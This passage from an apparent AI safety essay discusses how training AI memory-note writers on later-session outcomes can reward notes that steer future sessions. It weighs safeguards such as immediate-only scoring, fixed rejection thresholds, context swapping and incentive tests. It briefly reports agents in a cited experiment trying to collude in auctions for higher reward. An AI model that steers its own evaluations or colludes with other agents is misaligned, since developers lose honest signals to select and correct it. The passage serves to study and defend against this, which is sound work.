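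It would be stricter to make the immediate score a condition than to add it to the reward, so that the writer gets credit for later success only if the verifier accepts every claim in the note. But if the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of true claims, and its errors were independent, an honest note with four claims would pass only about 32% of the time. Notes like D would still pass as easily as any other honest note.

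### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to choose checkpoints, prompts and length limits by immediate scores alone, computed on fixed recordings and fixed starting stores. Averaging scores over live sessions would bias the comparison, because each writer's earlier notes have already changed the sessions it now records. A writer whose notes lead to quiet, simple sessions would look better at recording than it is.

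This gives up a lot of information. Immediate scores are poor at ranking good writers, so the developer may pick a worse one. Relying on them also rules out discoveries that nobody knows how to score in advance. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about their method, MONA, which would have struggled to find the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against a champion, because the move rested on foresight that surprised human experts.

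A developer can keep some of the lost information by using later results only to reject writers whose notes lead to clearly bad sessions, then choosing among the rest by their immediate scores. Notes that steer later sessions then bring no advantage beyond helping a writer pass the rejection threshold, as long as the developer fixes that threshold in advance. If the developer raises it after every round, later results gradually go back to ranking the writers.

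Context swapping can also be applied to evaluation. Each candidate adds one note to each of several stores built by other writers and gets only that note's immediate score. If a note makes later sessions easier, it helps whichever writer comes next. However, the test can't measure what builds up over many sessions, such as a consistent index, and it penalises a writer whose format differs from the others'. *MemEvolve* (2025) is somewhat encouraging because memory systems that it evolved with one agent and language model also improved the performance of other agents and models. But those tests moved whole systems and didn't mix notes by different writers in one store.

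Developers could also run a test like Krueger and colleagues' on their entire process, including the selection. They would construct pairs of sessions in which a particular omission lowers the first note's score and raises the second's, then compare how often writers make that omission with and without selection. Failing the test would be strong evidence of a revealed incentive, but passing would be weaker evidence that there is none, because training can miss a strategy that the rewards favour. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could have earned more by taking turns to win auctions at low prices. They tried coordinating, and the higher rewards reached the training signal, but they always went back to bidding against each other. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training set-up, so agents trained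 with a better one might have learned the strategy.
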